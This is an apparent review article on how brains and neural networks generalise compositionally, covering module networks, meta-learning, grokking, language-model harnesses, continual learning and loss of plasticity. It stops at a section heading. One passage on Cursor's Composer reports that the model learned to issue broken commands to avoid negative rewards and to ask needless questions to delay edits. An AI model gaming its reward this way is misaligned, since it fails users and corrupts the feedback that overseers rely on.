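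The 27.5% of participants who later reported noticing the repetition had an early advantage of 27 percentage points on the reusable order, compared with six points for the rest. Early in the session, activity in the entorhinal cortex was more similar across the two halves of the zoo for the reusable feature than for the other feature. This fits the idea that the region represents features separately, but it didn't differ significantly from the hippocampus on this measure. The task may also have encouraged people to separate shape from texture, since each question was about only one of them.

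The simulated agents of 2025 never faced this difficulty because their design specified which inputs represented rewards and which represented walls, and that both would matter in the next environment.

### When the parts don't come apart

The model works when the world divides into known parts that change independently, which is only partly true of offices. If the robot pushes one trolley into another, the movement of the second depends on the first. If a door opens only for someone with a badge, the robot must consider whether it is carrying one to predict whether the door will open. Even the vector to the delivery point depends partly on the wall. When the robot tries to drive through the wall, its position stays the same, so it must update the vector from its actual movement rather than the command to its wheels.

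Actions also need a consistent meaning, as they do for a coordinate code. A lift that goes to a different floor each time the robot presses the same button would break this rule. Bakermans expects the approach to extend to any structured space where actions have consistent meanings, including spaces that aren't physical. Finally, the parts must already be known. The robot would have no vector for the first revolving door it encountered, so $f$ would have no input for it.

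Bakermans and colleagues accept that composition suits worlds that known parts describe perfectly, whereas a system that learns transitions from experience can eventually represent any pattern of links. They suggest that the brain uses both. Composition would provide fast, approximately correct behaviour on arrival, and slower learning of the actual transitions would then correct it. The robot, for example, would use vectors to find a reasonable first route, then learn from experience that the canteen door sticks.

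People seem to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, tested 401 people in grids of 64 squares, each marked by a picture. On every trial, participants briefly saw some landmarks and the goal on a new map, then had to reach the goal from an unfamiliar starting point. At each step they could choose either a direction or the picture on a neighbouring square. In the first experiment, with 200 people, participants reached the goal in the fewest steps when free to mix the two. They did much worse using only pictures and slightly worse using only directions, particularly when there were obstacles.

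When people had the choice, they used directions for 74% of steps in open grids and 64% in cluttered ones, and tended to switch to pictures near landmarks and the goal. Neural networks that Lan and colleagues trained on many such grids developed nearly the same mix of directions and pictures. The pictures don't show exactly what people had stored, but the pattern fits a system that starts with a rough vector and relies on known links where it has them.

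New parts are harder to handle because the vector codes in the 2025 simulations were built in. Bakermans reported in 2022 that a system can learn such codes by predicting actions. The 2025 paper suggests two possible roles for replay but simulates neither. When known parts describe an experience badly, replay might help the brain construct a new part. During sleep, replay might also train $f$ on imaginary environments made from known parts, including arrangements the animal has never met. The robot would then learn slowly about its first revolving door, train overnight on revolving doors in many imagined places, and treat the next one as a familiar part.

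## What makes neural networks generalise systematically

The simulated agents that built their state from vectors did not have to discover the parts of their world, because their designers had given walls and rewards separate inputs. Most neural networks are not given this separation. A network that receives pixels and words may or may not learn to treat "fetch" and "cup" as separate parts, depending on how its units are connected and on its training data. Some researchers therefore build the separation into the network. Others change only the training, and a few have recently used ordinary software outside the network to combine the parts.

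### Networks made of modules

A *neural module network* consists of small networks, each intended for one job, much as a program consists of functions. For the question "Is there an A left of a B?", one module could find the A, another could find the B, and a third could compare their positions. If each module does its intended job, the network can also answer questions about pairs of letters that never occurred together in training.

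Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested this idea with small pictures of five letters or digits. Each question named two characters and asked whether one was left of, right of, above or below the other. With 36 characters and four relations, there are

$$36 \times 35 \times 4 = 5{,}040$$

possible questions. In the hardest version of the test, each character had a single partner in training, so every question that began with A might end with B. The networks trained on 144 questions and faced the other 4,896 in the test. Easier versions had more partners per character, but every version had a million training examples, so only the variety of the questions changed.

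The modular network had three modules of identical design. In the *tree* layout, one module processed the picture to find the first character and another to find the second. Both passed their results to the third, which also received the word for the relation. The tree network was nearly perfect even on the hardest version. MAC and FiLM, two more general networks for answering questions about images, got 14% and 35% of the answers wrong. Guessing would get 50% wrong.

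The layout mattered as much as the modules. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same three modules in a chain, each working on the previous one's output, the network did barely better than guessing on new pairs, though it had no trouble when training included every question. The researchers had chosen the tree because they knew how the questions worked. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) also reports that modular networks outperformed MAC and FiLM, with the caveat that the comparison isn't direct because the modular networks receive the best layout for each question.

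Bahdanau and colleagues then let the network learn parts of this design. When it started with a 10% preference for the tree, it usually settled on the chain, and on the hardest version it got between 32% and 48% of the answers wrong. When it started at 90%, it kept the tree. In another experiment, they fixed the tree but made the network learn which word to send to which module. With one partner per character in training, it got 27% of the answers wrong on average. With two, nine out of ten runs were almost perfect, so slightly more varied training data usually let the network learn an assignment that the designers had otherwise set by hand.

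MAC also solved the hardest version in three of 15 runs. In those runs, one of its units had learned to focus on the first character and another on the second. So a general network can find the right separation by itself, but not reliably. Fodor and McLaughlin had criticised connectionist networks for this lack of reliability in 1990.

### When modules specialise

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) explains why networks don't find the separation more often, for a family of simple datasets. In one of them, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, with two possible values for each. The network receives these three features, coded as +1 or −1, and a label unique to each object. It has to produce directions to the object, which depend only on the features, and a memorised routine that is different for every object.

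A network can compute the directions from the features, the labels or both. All three options fit the training data perfectly, but labels are useless for objects that were not in that data.

Jarvis and colleagues build their definition of systematicity on this difference. Let the inputs $X$ consist of features $\Omega_x$ and labels $\Gamma_x$, and the outputs $Y$ of directions $\Omega_y$ and routines $\Gamma_y$. The *rank* of a dataset is, roughly, the number of independent patterns in it. Systematic generalisation is then "the identification and learning of lower-rank sub-structure", where

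$$\operatorname{rank} \mathbb{E}[\Omega_x \Omega_x^\top] < \operatorname{rank} \mathbb{E}[XX^\top], \qquad \operatorname{rank} \mathbb{E}[\Omega_y \Omega_x^\top] < \operatorname{rank} \mathbb{E}[YX^\top].$$

In the example, the features have rank 3 and the whole dataset has rank 8. A network that learns everything together needs all eight objects, while one that learns the directions from the features alone needs only three.

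Three objects are enough only if no two of them are opposites. A large red square and a small blue circle have the same code with the signs reversed, so a linear network that has learned one learns nothing new from the other. Of the 56 ways to choose three objects, 32 contain no opposites, so three random objects are enough 57% of the time. Four random objects are enough in 64 of 70 cases, or 91%.

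The analysis covers linear networks, whose output is the input multiplied by two tables of weights. Such networks can't do much, but mathematicians can calculate exactly how they learn. The networks learn the strongest correlations in the data first. Because features and labels always occur together, the strongest correlation includes both, and a network with one shared hidden layer can't link features to directions without also linking labels to directions. Jarvis and colleagues proved this for every dataset in the family.

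The contamination can be mild. Their equations imply that a fully trained network takes this share of its answer about a direction from the features:

$$\frac{2^n}{2^n + k r^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number of labels per object and $r$ is the strength of the labels. With three features and one label of strength 1, the share is $8/9$. With ten such labels it is $8/18$, less than half. Neither network is systematic under the definition, which requires complete separation, but an engineer might be happy with the first.

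Splitting the network helps only if the split is exact. The network becomes systematic when one module receives only features and produces only directions. Separate hidden layers for directions and routines aren't enough if the labels still reach the layer for directions. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to detect red. If many red things in its training pictures carry a Ferrari logo, the module learns something about Ferraris and then relies on car-like features when it should find a red ball.

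In another experiment, a nonlinear network was trained on pictures of three handwritten digits to name each digit and to identify the whole number among 1,000 possibilities. When the two tasks shared layers, learning the 1,000 labels interfered with learning the digits. Giving each task its own layers let the network name digits almost perfectly in new pictures, although it still did badly on the whole numbers.

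As with the tree layout, someone has to know where to make the split, and the theory doesn't explain how a network could find it. Nor does it prove that every undivided network must fail. Each example in its datasets has a unique label, which encourages memorisation.

### An agent in a room

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) kept a conventional network and changed the agent's environment in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. The agent moved around a simulated 3D room, which it saw through a first-person camera, and followed instructions such as "lift a helicopter". It had 26 actions for moving, looking, and gripping and turning objects.

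In one experiment, the agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When tested on lifting the others, it performed almost perfectly. In another, it learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time. This resembles the delivery robot's grid of commands, with "put pencil" as an empty cell.

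A harder instruction revealed the effect of vocabulary size. The agent learned to find every object, and also to respond to "find a not box" by going to the other of two objects in the room. Hill and colleagues varied how many words it practised negating:

| Words negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

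With six words, the agent went to the object it should have avoided more often than the 50% expected from random choice. The researchers suspect that it had learned "not box" as a name for the other objects in its small training set. With 100 words, learning a list of objects for each such name becomes much less useful than learning a general idea of "not".

The agent's viewpoint also affected how well it generalised. To compare the 3D room with a flat grid world, Hill and colleagues cut the set to ten objects and trained the agent to put only three of them on the bed. With the other seven, it succeeded 63% of the time in the 3D room, but only 40% in a grid world seen from above. Centring the view of the grid on the agent raised its accuracy to 60%, although this version was harder to learn. In an agent-centred view, a bed two squares to the right looks the same wherever the agent stands,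 just as the vector to a wall end stayed the same in the navigation models. Hiding part of the grid without centring the view didn't help in the same way.

The last factor was visual variety. One network had to decide from a single still image which of two objects matched a phrase like "red ball". An agent with nearly the same network could walk up to the objects. On new combinations of colour and shape, the still-image network was right 80% of the time and the agent 100%. The still-image network reached only 95% even in training, perhaps because it saw the objects from further away, so some of the gap may come from difficulty recognising the objects rather than from weaker generalisation.

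These results don't necessarily contradict the proof about linear networks, even though the agent had no separate modules for verbs and nouns, because the two studies test different things. Jarvis and colleagues require that nothing irrelevant influences the answer, while Hill and colleagues count how often the agent does the right thing, and no input in their room was a unique tag for "lift helicopter". The simulation also made the task easier. For example, lifting an object didn't depend on its shape, so the same routine worked for helicopters and toothbrushes.

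### Practice at learning new languages

The agent became more systematic as a side effect of its varied surroundings. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network for systematicity directly, using a method called *meta-learning for compositionality* (MLC). Training consists of a long series of episodes, each with its own miniature language. In each episode, the network receives a few examples of the language and has to interpret new instructions in it. A word that means "red" in one episode may mean "repeat three times" in the next. Memorising word meanings therefore doesn't help, so the network has to get better at working them out and combining them.

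In one episode, the examples include the following:

| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

"Fep" gives the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. Other examples in the episode show that "kiki" applies last, so it divides the instruction "wif blicket dax kiki lug" into "wif blicket dax", which gives green red green, and "lug", which gives blue. Swapping them gives blue green red green.

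Lake and Baroni gave this language to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and then interpreted ten new instructions. They also gave it to a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights that they had trained on 100,000 episodes with other randomly generated grammars. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

| | People | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
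| Errors that translated each word into one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The scores are so similar partly by design. Lake and Baroni mixed typical human errors into the training data at about the rate people made them, and the MLC figures come from sampling the network's answers at random. When the network always gave its most likely answer, the most systematic of ten training runs got everything right. The similarity in scores is therefore weak evidence about whether people and the network use the same process, but the perfect run shows that an ordinary transformer can acquire this skill without built-in rules.

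MLC also helped on two older tests, SCAN and COGS, for which Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words from one episode to the next. In SCAN's test of new combinations with "jump", MLC's error rate was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same transformer with ordinary training. On the COGS tests that put known words in new positions, the error rates were 0.87% and 6.08% respectively. However, MLC's error rate was 100% on longer SCAN sequences and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS.

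Lake and Baroni say that they have successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. But Fodor and McLaughlin's old objection still applies, and so does Vegner and colleagues' complaint about behavioural evidence, since a matching answer doesn't reveal how the network represented "kiki". Lake and Baroni also acknowledge that their method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if the instructions are new, but doesn't give the network a general ability to handle kinds of generalisation it hasn't practised.

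That may be acceptable for the design goal. The network first learned how to learn a small language, and then needed only 14 examples of a new one. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect with different material. After meta-learning, a network could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

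### More kinds of example, or just more examples?

Shuffling word meanings gives a network plenty of practice with words but none with new sentence structures, and MLC failed on those. Moisio and colleagues think this imbalance explains much of the apparent weakness of transformers. They measure *type diversity*, the number of different constructions that can produce a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one construction for noun phrases, and "a cat on a mat" comes from another. Adding thousands of sentences about cats and mice doesn't raise this number unless one of them uses a new construction, such as "a dog eating a bone", which raises it by one.

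COGS contains about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase. Networks trained on it handled new words well and new structures badly, and earlier researchers concluded that structure is inherently harder for them. Moisio and colleagues tested this by adding constructions one at a time and measuring accuracy on subjects like "the pizza in the oven". Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above:

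| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6% |
| The same phrases, as objects | 17% |
| Adjectives | 26% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55% |
| Plurals | 69% |
| New verb tenses | 73% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92% |

Phrases in *object* position help with a test about subjects because they make it easier to infer that noun phrases are interchangeable. If "a dog eating a bone" appears only as a subject and "a cat on a mat" only as an object, the network has little evidence that they are the same kind of thing. The evidence is stronger once one of them appears in both positions. The verb tenses serve as a check, because they add variety without adding noun phrases. They raised accuracy by only four points, well within the variation between training runs.

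Moisio and colleagues then built 120 versions of SCAN with different amounts of variety at three levels: single verbs, verb phrases such as "jump opposite right", and whole commands. At each level, accuracy on a new item rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as they added other items of the same type. Generalising to new structures was no harder than generalising to new words when both were equally varied.

Some kinds of variety can also reduce generalisation. Adding 90 verb-phrase constructions raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when the data contained only ten extra verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when the data already contained 90 extra verbs, probably because a dataset of fixed size then had fewer examples of each construction.

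The remedy is far from complete. On SLOG, a harder benchmark related to COGS, the changes that Moisio and colleagues made raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Some of that gain came from the format of the answers rather than from variety, and accuracy on subjects with relative clauses hardly improved. Moisio and colleagues also point out a fault in COGS that is relevant to MLC's total failure, which is that two of its three structural tests require symbols that never appear in training. This makes those tests practically impossible for this kind of network.

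*Scale* usually means the amount of training data, the amount of computation and the number of weights. Scale could explain why the largest language models are much more capable than the small networks in these experiments, but so could the variety of constructions in their training data, since a larger collection of text normally contains more constructions. The success of large models therefore doesn't show whether scale or variety matters.

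Small experiments can separate the effects of variety and quantity in training data by holding one fixed. Bahdanau and colleagues always used a million examples, and MAC's errors fell from 14% when each character was paired with one other in training to 0.5% when it was paired with 18. Giving MAC more units or modules didn't significantly narrow its gap to the tree-structured network. In the COGS experiments, adding 60% more sentences of the kinds already in the training set made no difference. These results suggest that variety helps more than quantity. But 60% is a tiny increase by the standards of language models, and the SCAN networks had only about a million weights, so these tests don't show that quantity would still be useless at a thousand times the size.

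### Two-step facts and very long training

Longer training is another way to scale up. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task on which it seems to produce systematic generalisation where there was none before. For example, a network that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 has to say when Barack's wife was born, without writing down the intermediate step.

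A standard transformer often can't answer a question that requires looking up two facts in sequence, such as identifying Michelle and then finding her year of birth. It processes the question through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and tends to retrieve facts in the early layers. By the time it has identified Michelle, processing has reached later layers, which may not contain her year of birth. He and colleagues therefore used a transformer that applies the same weights repeatedly, so that it can look up the second fact in the same weights where it found the first.

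The dataset contained 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts about them. The network learned every fact individually, but 2,000 of the facts never appeared in a two-step question during training. The test used two-step questions that combined these 2,000 facts, and is similar to SCAN's "jump" test.

The network learned to answer its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to represent the correct middle entity, such as Michelle, when it processed a new combination. Its final answers to new combinations became reliable only after a million steps. Researchers call it *grokking* when performance on new cases rises long after performance on the training data has levelled off.

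He and colleagues doubt that the prolonged training produces a new way of reasoning. The network already used the same path, through the middle entity, for two-step questions about facts it had practised combining. The extra training seems to connect the held-out facts to this path. When they instead added questions that used each held-out fact once as the first step and once as the second, always paired with a fact the network had practised combining, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 training steps.

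But this shortcut makes the test easier, because each fact has now appeared in both positions and only the pairing is new. Passing requires only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale, whereas the original test required the network to use facts in positions where they had never appeared.

A network could also score well using a different mechanism. When the added questions used held-out facts only as second steps, accuracy rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the network no longer reached its answers through the correct middle entity. The difference mattered when He and colleagues taught the networks 2,000 new facts, because this network memorised them but didn't learn to combine them.

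Even the better networks could use a new fact immediately only in the first step of a question. When the fact belonged in the second step, they found the right middle entity but failed to retrieve the answer. To use it there, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples with the new facts. A robot with this weakness could learn that the post room is behind the canteen and answer questions that begin with the post room, but fail when that fact comes second. The result applies only to transformers with shared weights, but those handle such questions best.

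### Composition outside the network

For long tasks, people usually run a language model inside a *harness*, software that decides what text the model receives, carries out its commands and returns the results. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a good harness can divide an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces and combine them itself, so the network only has to handle the familiar pieces.

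Their main example is the Recursive Language Model. The harness stores a long document outside the model's input. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. Suppose the delivery robot's log has 500 entries, and someone wants to know how many describe a blocked door. The program could send 50 entries at a time, ask which ones do, and add up the ten counts. For 50,000 entries, it would make a thousand such calls. Each call in the longer job looks just like a call in the shorter one, whereas reading all 50,000 entries at once would be a very different task from reading 500.

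To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on short versions of six tasks and tested them on versions between two and 64 times as long. The model without a harness often did better in training but improved less on the long versions. With the Recursive Language Model, performance on long tasks rose roughly in step with performance on short ones. A simpler harness that only ran programs also did well on tasks that ordinary code could solve, but the calls to fresh copies of the model were essential when each piece needed judgement, as with blocked doors. The method also transferred between subjects. A model trained to find documents with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems.

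They then moved to eight harder benchmarks. These are the average scores for Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.5 |
| In the harness, without further training | 46.1 |
| After trial-and-error training on the earlier short tasks | 48.5 |
| After trial-and-error training on invented tasks | 52.9 |
| After training on worked solutions to invented tasks | 58.5 |

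The first gap overstates the value of composition. The model alone scored zero on a benchmark with roughly 456 million tokens (word fragments) of text, far more than it can read at once, so some of the benefit comes from storage rather than composition. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored lower in the harness (15.3) than alone (22.6) until it had trained on the invented tasks.

The earlier short tasks helped little because they didn't share a solution method with the new benchmarks, and scores fell slightly on three of the eight. The invented tasks worked better because Zhang and colleagues had designed them to share one. For each benchmark, they gave a stronger model separate example data and asked it to find a suitable program, then to invent tasks with different content that the same program could solve. So the knowledge of how to divide up each kind of problem came largely from outside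 the network, as the tree layout had in 2018, though the network still had to recognise when to use that knowledge.

The last experiment comes closest to a test of new combinations. Zhang and colleagues took 87 problems that the trained model could solve 97.5% of the time and joined them into random chains of four. Solving one problem unlocked the next. If the four were independent, the model should complete about

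$$0.975^4 \approx 90\%$$

of the chains. It completed 55.2%. Advice to hand the rest of the chain to a fresh copy after each problem made things worse, at 47.2%. After training on how to do this, the model completed 77.5%. The expected 90% may be slightly too high, because the researchers had picked problems on which the model did well. Even so, a model that has every part can evidently lose a good deal when it has to string the parts together, and a better harness can win back much of the loss.

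Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must keep the parts of a problem separate and combine them by explicit rules. The harness does this with pieces of text, but a neural network writes the program.

### Right once, or right every time

Zhang and colleagues also mention that language models can give very different answers to inputs that mean the same thing. A model may therefore answer a question correctly but fail when someone rewords it.

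Consistency matters for systematicity because a systematic system's answer depends on the relevant parts and how they fit together. Someone who can work out which of two parcels is heavier should still be able to do so when the parcels are a different colour or the question is worded differently. If a model fails on such a variant, something irrelevant has probably affected its answer, much as the labels did in the linear networks.

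But consistency doesn't measure systematicity directly. A variant of a question may not be new to the model, and repeating an identical question tests only how much the answers vary by chance. Small error rates also add up. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would get ten in a row right only $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ of the time.

A system can also be consistently wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples from mathematics in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, responded very consistently to altered versions of a problem but got the answer wrong, and others in which it was right but its responses varied widely. A robot that takes every cup to the wrong room is consistent too, so its engineers would still have to test it on commands kept out of its training to find out whether it can recombine what it knows.

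## The case for learning ahead and the case for continuing to learn

A robot that already knows what corridors, doors and lifts have in common has an obvious advantage on its first morning in a new building. It is less obvious how much of its learning should happen before that morning. The argument for doing as much as possible in advance has four premises and a conclusion:

1. New tasks share parts or structure with old ones.
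2. A system can learn these before anyone knows what the new tasks will be.
3. When a new task arrives, the system can tell which parts and structures apply.
4. Experience gathered during a task is slow, costly or risky.
5. Therefore, systems should learn ahead of time wherever they can.

The aim Whittington and his co-authors described in 2022 depends on something like these premises, though they didn't set it out in this form. The most prominent critics of that aim, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, accept more of the argument than one might expect.

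### A world bigger than the agent

Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and Javed is his former student. Their *big world hypothesis* challenges the first two premises. In a summary of a talk by Javed, the Alberta research institute Amii (2023) wrote that the world is often "multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent", so the agent can't represent the best policy or the true value of each state. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton attributes the world's size to the many other agents in it. An agent can therefore store only a rough approximation. An approximation that suits one part of the world will be poor in another, so the agent has to keep adjusting it.

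Suppose the delivery robot has room for only one number to predict how long it will wait for a lift. The wait is always 60 seconds in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, and the robot takes the lift 50 times in each half of the day. With a fixed prediction, it can't do better than an average error of 20 seconds. If it instead moves its prediction halfway towards each wait it experiences, its errors after noon add up to

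$$40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + \cdots \approx 80 \text{ seconds},$$

or 1.6 seconds per trip. The lifts follow the same pattern every day, so more training in advance wouldn't improve the fixed prediction. The robot gains from continuing to learn because it can't store the whole pattern.

A second number would solve this problem, since the robot could then learn both waits in advance and stop. So the hypothesis requires that there always be another pattern the agent has no room for. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) supports this with a proof. It treats the agent as a program running inside the same computer that simulates its world. However large the agent is, it is then equivalent to one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states. Earlier versions of the hypothesis had to impose a limit on the agent by hand. But the proof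 doesn't show how much a particular robot would lose if it stopped learning.

Experiments haven't settled that either. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) say that a small agent needs to take in the right information, keep it, and discard it when it is no longer useful. They complain that existing test environments change in unnatural ways and don't adequately capture the difference in size between agent and world.

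A huge world can also be repetitive. The rules of path integration, for example, are the same in every open-plan office. The first premise therefore holds for some kinds of structure. The second premise needs qualifying, because a system with finite capacity can learn only some of the shared parts in advance, and its designers have to choose them without knowing the tasks.

Javed illustrates this difficulty with a drone that must navigate by echoes, as a bat does. He argues that no amount of artificial training data would prepare it unless human experts first worked out which data it needed. His interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers must have repeatedly compared the simulator with real roads and corrected it. On his account, the engineers were learning from experience in place of the cars.

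Neither critic opposes preparation. Javed is happy with as much training before release as anyone likes, and objects only that the learning then stops. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones instead of learning from scratch. (The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so they have a stake in the question.)

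### Which building is this?

The third premise fails if a system can't recognise its situation. According to a lecture at McGill University (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning is enough if an agent can see both its current state and which environment it is in, but an agent that sees only the state has to keep adapting. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed that limited training can put an agent in that position even when its observations contain everything it needs.

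Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. A hand-drawn map at the entrance shows the right enclosure. The robot could also look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. With enough practice it can read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so training teaches it to rely on the map. But if it hasn't seen enough maps to read every new one, and reads only 80% of them correctly, say, it would do better to look through the windows.

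Ghosh and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about the environment itself. After the training data $D$, many environments $M$ are still possible. If the agent's initial beliefs about them were right, the expected performance of a policy $\pi$ in the test is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy would earn in $M$. The best policy therefore treats each episode as if someone had drawn one of the possible environments at random and not revealed which.

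Suppose a sign in building fifty-one shows whether the post room is behind the left door or the right. The robot has never seen a sign in this style, and its best reading makes the left door 80% likely. It can keep trying doors until it finds the room or has failed 20 times:

| Strategy | Average number of wrong doors |
|---|---|
| Always try the left door | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Choose at random each time, left with probability 2/3 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 |
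| Try left, then right | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

Standard training produces the first strategy, because the robot could read every sign in the training buildings and never needed a second try. The second is the best strategy for a robot without memory. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a robot should choose each option with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the option is correct, here $\sqrt{0.8}$ and $\sqrt{0.2}$. The third requires the robot to remember which door it has tried.

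The same failure occurred in a real network that had to label pictures of clothing and could keep guessing until it was right. After training on 10,000 pictures, it either labelled a new picture correctly on the first guess or repeated the same wrong answer. A version that tried the labels from most to least likely did better on new pictures, although both did equally well in training.

An agent sometimes has to act to find out which environment it is in. Suppose a robot is in a lift with two unmarked buttons. In half of all buildings, each press of the first button earns the robot one point and each press of the second loses it two. In the other half, the effects are reversed. A robot without memory loses half a point per press on average, so it should press neither button, even though doing nothing is not the best action in either kind of building. A robot with memory can press one button,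 losing half a point on average, and then earn a point from every later press. Ghosh and colleagues use essentially the memoryless version of this example to prove that the best policy under uncertainty may consist entirely of actions that would be wrong if the agent knew its environment.

They also tested a practical method on four Procgen games with the usual 200 training levels. It trains four policies on overlapping selections of levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and keeps an action available if any of the four favours it. On new levels, the method beat a standard one in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard method ended up worse than the random policy it started from. The new method hedges between possibilities but doesn't deliberately gather information, so these results support only part of the theory.

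Recognising the relevant parts may not be enough if the meaning of each part depends on the others. Morning sunlight can mean that the alarm is about to ring or that you have overslept, depending on the season. *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) compared an ideal observer that considers such interactions with one that treats each variable separately. The second was less accurate, and in a sizeable share of cases further evidence pushed it towards the wrong answer. Schwarcz also trained a network that learned the interactions from experience and could then handle combinations of variables that had never occurred together in training, but only if the world it was trained in had enough variables.

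Problems with the third premise, like these, don't necessarily require relearning. A system can practise exploring and adapting in advance, as the Adaptive Agent did, and then do both with fixed weights. But this supports only a weaker premise, that the system can find out what applies with an amount of effort that depends on the environment.

### The price of experience

The fourth premise is plausible for a robot that might hit somebody while it experiments, but much less plausible for software with many users. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described training its model Composer on real use, a process that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor finds a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it, and training on real users avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce. For Composer, realistic experience is therefore easier to get after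 release than before.

The gains were modest. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. The model also learned unwanted behaviour from this easily collected experience, issuing broken commands to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

Factories also produce new data as they run. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, during which the company introduced 25 new product configurations. The machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch every time. Methods designed to learn about new configurations without forgetting the old ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included fine-tuning,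 other online methods and separate models for each configuration. Because these alternatives also learn from new data, the result is better evidence about *how* to continue learning than about whether to prepare less.

Avoiding experience can be risky too. Suppose an action earns one point in 99% of the buildings the robot might be in and costs 200 points in the rest. Its average value is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 200 = -1.01.$$

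A robot that acts on its most likely guess would take this action every time. If a short check reliably identified the bad buildings, the robot could earn 0.99 points on average, so the check would be worth up to one point. Whether the fourth premise favours preparation therefore depends on how the drawbacks of gathering experience compare with the harm a mistake would do.

### Networks that stop learning

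The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that preparation doesn't damage a system's ability to learn later. If some online learning will always be necessary, a robot that is excellent on its first day but can't improve may be a poor choice.

Neural networks can get worse at learning new things, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. It can occur without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities, and vice versa. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported that two standard methods, DQN and Rainbow, performed poorly when they had to keep learning as their tasks changed. It concluded that "no amount of prior learning is sufficient" in a complex world that keeps changing.

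The classic demonstration is by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to create a long series of small tasks in which a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder. Early on, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a far simpler linear network, and some did worse.

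In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still being trained on the earlier ones. Its earlier learning helped at first, making it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. That advantage disappeared after about 40 classes, and with all 100 the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch.

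Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. A standard method called PPO did well until the first change, then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about three million steps, so a changing environment isn't the only cause. In the affected networks, many units had become almost permanently inactive, and the remaining activity was less varied.

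Two remedies worked well. One keeps the weights small, and the other, *continual backpropagation*, gives new random weights to a tiny proportion of little-used units at each step. Several popular techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse. Since simple changes to training can preserve plasticity, preparation doesn't inevitably reduce it. However, these experiments switched from one narrow task to another and didn't test whether broad preparation causes its own difficulties.

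### The Banyan study

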